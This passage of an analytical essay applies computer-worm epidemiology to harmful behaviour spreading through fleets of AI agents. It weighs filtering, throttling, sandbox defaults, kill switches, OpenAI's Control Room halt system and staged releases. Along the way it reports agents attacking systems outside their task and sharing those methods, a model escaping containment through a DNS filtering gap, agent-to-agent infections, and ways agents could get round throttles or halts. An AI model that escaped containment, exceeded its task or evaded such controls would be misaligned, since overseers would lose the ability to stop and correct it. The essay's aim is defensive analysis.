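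z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

A 30-minute delay gives an R0 of 1.5, and the worm infects about 59% of vulnerable machines. With a delay of an hour, it infects about 94%.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time to react. At 100 probes per second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting, or 18 minutes with content filtering, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. These figures assume that every machine takes part and gets each warning at the same moment, so real defenders would have to react even faster.

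For agents, blacklisting means isolating infected copies one at a time. In the earlier example of 100,000 copies, each would have to be isolated within half an hour. Blacklisting would do little about messages that stay on a shared board.

Content filtering means blocking a harmful message once someone has recognised it. It should work best against fixed texts, such as the web pages and marketplace add-ons that spread *AgentWorm*'s infection, and less well against messages that agents rewrite as they pass them on. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering would do no better than blacklisting against a worm that changed its code for every machine it infected. A half-finished unsafe plan may share no wording with the next one.

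### How much of the network a filter has to cover

Moore and colleagues also simulated filters that covered only part of the internet, using a map of 6,378 networks that contained machines infected by Code Red. With a reaction time of two hours, filters at the borders of 75% of customer networks let the worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

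A fast worm can spread widely through small gaps in filtering. Filters at the top 100 providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm that sent 100 probes per second still infected at least 18% of those machines within a day, however quickly the filters started. If the worm probed at random, the remaining 1.1% of paths would let the number of infected machines double about every two hours.

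In general, a filter that blocks a fraction f of contacts stops an outbreak only if:

f > 1 − 1/R0

In the example of 100,000 copies, R0 is 40, so the filter has to catch 97.5% of infectious messages to stop the outbreak. A filter that catches 90% would not stop it but would lengthen the doubling time from 21 minutes to 4.6 hours, giving people time to respond.

The operator of a fleet of agents has an advantage over the internet's defenders in filtering. If all messages between agents pass through one server, a filter on that server covers every path the operator knows about. It would miss paths that nobody knows about, such as the package service that OpenAI's July agents shared.

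Sandboxing also works only if people turn it on. OpenClaw's sandbox setting stopped every infection attempt in the laboratory, but *AgentWorm* surveyed public configurations and found none with the controls that could break the infection cycle switched on. The default setting probably matters more than the quality of an optional control, as the history of Windows also suggests.

After the July incident, OpenAI removed the package service from its research containers and began requiring virtual machines for high-risk model code, with two independent layers of network isolation. Such barriers can still have gaps. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

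### Limiting new contacts

A throttle slows an infected machine without anyone having to recognise the worm. This works, Williamson argues in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), because a worm contacts as many different machines as it can, whereas an ordinary computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a version of the throttle that remembers the last five addresses a computer has contacted. It lets connections to those addresses through at once and puts all others in a queue, releasing one address per second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all new connections, because ordinary use rarely puts more than a handful of requests in the queue.

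The throttle stopped the 2001 worm Nimda in a quarter of a second, after it had made one connection. It stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before it made any connections. A test worm that tried 20 addresses per second made five connections before the throttle stopped it at 5.4 seconds.

Under the same rules, a machine infected with Code Red, which tried about six addresses per second, would have filled the queue in about 20 seconds. By then it would have reached about 20 addresses, giving it roughly a one-in-600 chance of finding a victim. If every computer had used a throttle, Code Red could not have spread.

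An attacker who knew about the throttle could stay below its limit by having the worm try only one new address per second. The worm would still spread, but far more slowly. Code Red would have doubled every 2.3 hours instead of every 23 minutes, and Slammer every 11 hours instead of every few seconds. Moore and colleagues therefore describe throttling as a way to slow a worm's growth, which would still be exponential.

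The throttle also has to be widespread. Without throttles, Nimda infected all 16 Windows machines on a test network in about 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of them made little difference. With three quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time, and with all of them throttled it did not spread. Sixteen machines are too few to show what partial coverage would do on the internet, since one or two unthrottled machines can quickly reach all the others.

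A throttled computer can still catch the worm, so the throttle mainly protects other people's machines, and owners have little reason to install one. The same is true for the owners of 40,000 separate OpenClaw agents. A company that runs its own fleet of agents has more reason to use throttles, because an outbreak would harm the company itself and it can throttle every copy.

*Virus throttling for instant messaging* is the closest precedent for agents. It proposes a throttle at the messaging server and finds that this would greatly reduce the effects of malware on the network it studied. Williamson notes that such a throttle most affects users with long contact lists, so it automatically weakens the network's hubs. In the example of 100,000 copies, a limit of one new recipient per hour instead of five would lower R0 from 40 to 8 and lengthen the doubling time to two hours.

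Agents could get around a simple copy of this throttle without trying. The throttle delays only messages to new contacts, so a failure that spreads through replies to regular contacts would not be slowed. One post to a channel with a thousand readers would count as a single message. The limit should therefore apply to the number of different agents that read an agent's output, including through files. Coordinating agents also have legitimate reasons to contact many others, so a limit low enough to stop a failure might also stop their work. Computer users faced less of this conflict, and Twycross and Williamson received no complaints about slower connections in preliminary trials.

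### Windows XP Service Pack 2

In August 2004, a year after the Blaster worm, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update for Windows XP. It turned on the built-in firewall, which had been off by default, and urged users to switch on automatic updates. The firewall rejected connections the computer had not requested, so a worm could not reach a flaw even if the owner had never patched it. In the model, the firewall lowered the susceptible share s for worms that attacked from the internet.

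The timing suggests that this helped. Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all appeared between 2001 and the spring of 2004. Over the next four years, until Conficker, few worms spread on that scale by attacking Windows directly. Zotob, in August 2005, mainly hit companies that still used the older Windows 2000.

However, Zotob is weaker evidence for the firewall than it looks, because other changes to Windows in Service Pack 2 would have protected a computer even with the firewall off. With the service pack installed, an attacker needed a valid login to use the flaw that Zotob exploited. The service pack also limited unanswered outgoing connection attempts and queued the rest, much like Williamson's throttle. Microsoft made all these changes at once, so the fall in worm outbreaks cannot show which of them mattered.

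In the same years, more homes also got routers that shielded their computers from unrequested connections, and some internet providers blocked the ports that worms used. Many attackers turned to making money from infected computers, and conspicuous worms are poorly suited to that. Comparing XP computers with and without the service pack would rule out some of these explanations, but people who install updates are probably more careful in other ways too.

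Conficker could later get past the firewall because offices often opened the port it attacked so that they could share files, and because the worm could also arrive on a USB stick. The evidence for automatic updates is stronger than the evidence for the firewall, because it also includes the higher Conficker infection rates in countries with more unlicensed Windows.

The most useful lesson for agents is to protect users by default. The service pack protected people who had made no decision about security. An agent framework could do the same by shipping with its sandbox on and its startup files locked, and by ignoring instructions from strangers unless the owner allows them. The comparison is limited because a firewall can reject an unrequested connection without reading it, whereas an agent has to read messages to do its work.

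### Making agents less ready to adopt a failure

Developers can retrain a model to resist a harmful message, give it safer standing instructions, or have another model check its actions. Retraining is the closest equivalent to a patch, but it usually makes a bad response less likely rather than impossible.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that the July agents had worked on. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions (the system prompt) and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use.

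This result does not show that instructions would have stopped the spread, because the test measures how often agents start misbehaving, whereas the adoption probability q is how often they copy others. If q also fell by a factor of 100, R0 in the example would drop from 40 to 0.4. But an agent that reads about a working method from hundreds of others might be harder to restrain than one working alone. OpenAI also had a reason to leave these safeguards out, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

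OpenAI also tested a reviewer, a second model that checks actions requiring special permission before an agent carries them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July record OpenAI tested. One flag could be enough to stop an agent, so the reviewer does not have to catch every action. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it fails to flag a method in one session, it will probably fail to flag it in the next, and agents can share that method with each other.

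WannaCry's accidental kill switch is the clearest example among worms of an intervention on q. Developers of agents could deliberately build in a kill switch by having every copy ask a central server for permission before each action.

Running several different models can also lower the share of susceptible agents, but in the earlier example, lowering it enough would have taken more than 40 models with no weakness in common.

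### Hosted models and downloaded models

How quickly a change to the model reaches every copy depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can replace it for all users without asking them. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o took about a day, far less time than most computer owners take to install a patch.

Recalling a model takes longer when its developer has many versions of it, so even a company that owns every copy needs an inventory of them. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down and its weights were locked away. Six days later, OpenAI found another saved version still in light use.

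A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but owners may not want it, and some will have built modified models from the old one, with the same weakness. A worm that installs its own model would keep using the version that works for its purposes. Downloaded models therefore resemble the unpatched computers that allowed Conficker to persist for years.

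Many agents fall between these cases. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer but may send its queries to a hosted model. The provider can then make the model more resistant or cut off the agent's access, but it cannot remove an infection from the agent's startup files. If the owner switches to another provider, the new model will read the same files.

Central control also carries the risk of a common-cause failure, because a faulty change reaches every copy just as quickly as a fix.

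### Welchia, the worm that removed a worm

The Welchia worm, also called Nachi, was released in August 2003, a week after Blaster appeared. It entered computers through the same Windows flaw, deleted Blaster, and tried to download Microsoft's patch and restart the machine. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

In theory, a counter-worm is an attractive way to raise the removal rate because it can clean more machines as it spreads, while ordinary clean-up is limited by the number of people available. It also patches the machines it cleans, so they do not become susceptible again.

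In practice, Welchia did a lot of harm. It sent a test message to every address before attacking it, and the traffic overwhelmed many networks. It disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, Air Canada's check-in systems and the US State Department's checks on visa applicants. It also restarted computers without their owners' consent.

Some of this damage came from careless design, but even a gentler counter-worm would add at least as much traffic as the original worm, because it must search for machines at least as fast to overtake it. If it starts a week late and spreads equally fast, it stays a week behind until the original runs out of targets. By then it can clean machines but can no longer prevent many infections.

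A similar approach with agents would be to post a message that tells infected copies to abandon a plan and pass the correction on. The message would work only on agents that obey unverified messages from other agents, and it would reinforce that habit. Copies might also reword the correction until it meant something else. An operator who can stop the copies directly doesn't need such a message, and one who can't would be changing other people's agents without permission, as Welchia's author did with other people's computers.

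### Resets and the 35-second halt

A reset is only a temporary fix if the weakness remains. Code Red came back after resets, and OpenAI's message board came back after it was wiped. OpenAI's later response worked better because it also stopped the runs and blocked new ones.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop runs. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a model can produce text only when a job requests it from the server, which first checks whether the job still has permission. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the server stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the server refuses all requests.

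For agents, 35 seconds is fast enough. With a doubling time of 21 minutes, an outbreak grows by about 2% in that time, whereas Slammer would have grown 17- to 50-fold. The time before anyone gives the order matters far more:

| Delay | Growth at a doubling time of 21 minutes |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds, for the halt itself | 2% |
| 30 minutes, to decide whether an alert is real | 2.7-fold |
| 1 hour, if the alert also takes 30 minutes to arrive | 7-fold |
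| 2.5 hours | 130-fold |

The middle rows are based on OpenAI's own rules. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes. The last row shows how long the company took to stop an agent in September, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's headline.

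Automatic rules can remove most of this delay. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits events that are never legitimate. Messages between agents usually are legitimate, so halting a fleet whenever agents exchanged them would do more harm than most failures.

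Control Room covers research jobs on OpenAI's own servers, and the company has separate arrangements for the services it sells. A halt also leaves agents' files and messages in place, and it cannot stop a worm that runs its own model on hijacked computers.

Refusing all requests when Control Room breaks down is safer, but it means a single breakdown can stop every research job that depends on it. OpenAI accepts that risk so that agents cannot escape a halt by disabling Control Room.

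### Rollback and staged release

A rollback, which replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, works well when the fault is in the new weights or instructions. But if the failure has already spread into agents' notes and files, the older version will read them too and may be just as easily influenced by them.

Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, asked developers whether they had tested the ability to roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours. In the example of 100,000 copies, a 12-hour rollback would come too late, because the outbreak reaches half its final size after 5.9 hours. Twelve hours is a reasonable target for a faulty update that harms users gradually.

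Staged release limits the damage in advance, because a developer gives a new version to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike's faulty file went out without this safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

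A small first stage of a release can give false reassurance about contagious failures. Suppose that only the new version has the weakness, and 1% of the 100,000 copies run it. R0 is then 0.4 instead of 40, so an outbreak that starts in one copy reaches fewer than two copies on average, including the first, and the release looks safe. R0 reaches 1, the threshold for sustained spread, when 2.5% of copies run the new version, and it reaches 4 at 10%. A large outbreak would therefore become likely only after the developer had gained confidence and widened the release.

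A better first stage would put the new copies in a separate group, where they exchange messages mainly with one another. Nearly every copy in the group would be susceptible, so a contagious failure could become noticeable while the group was still small and easy to stop.

### What defences cost

Agents that trust each other less may also work together less well. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated agents working towards a shared goal, let an attacker take over one, and saw harmful instructions pass from agent to agent over several steps.

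One paper tested two kinds of defence, a general safety instruction and a "vaccine" that gave agents false memories of having handled a harmful message safely. Both reduced the spread of harmful instructions but also tended to make the agents worse at collaborating. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the paper's term for this general trade-off, and lists secure large-scale coordination without loss of efficiency as an open problem.

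In the spread model, stopping the example outbreak by lowering the adoption probability alone would require agents to reject at least 39 of every 40 harmful messages they now accept. If they did this by becoming equally suspicious of all messages, they would also reject at least 39 of every 40 useful messages they now accept, and there would be little point in connecting them. A defence is worth having only if it distinguishes harmful messages from useful ones, so tests should measure how often agents reject each kind. *ORBIT* (2026), a newer framework for evaluating safety and security in groups of agents, could make it easier to compare defences on both measures.

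Monitoring uses more computing power but does not make healthy agents less cooperative. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. The extra computing may be easier to accept than the loss of cooperation caused by a general safety instruction.
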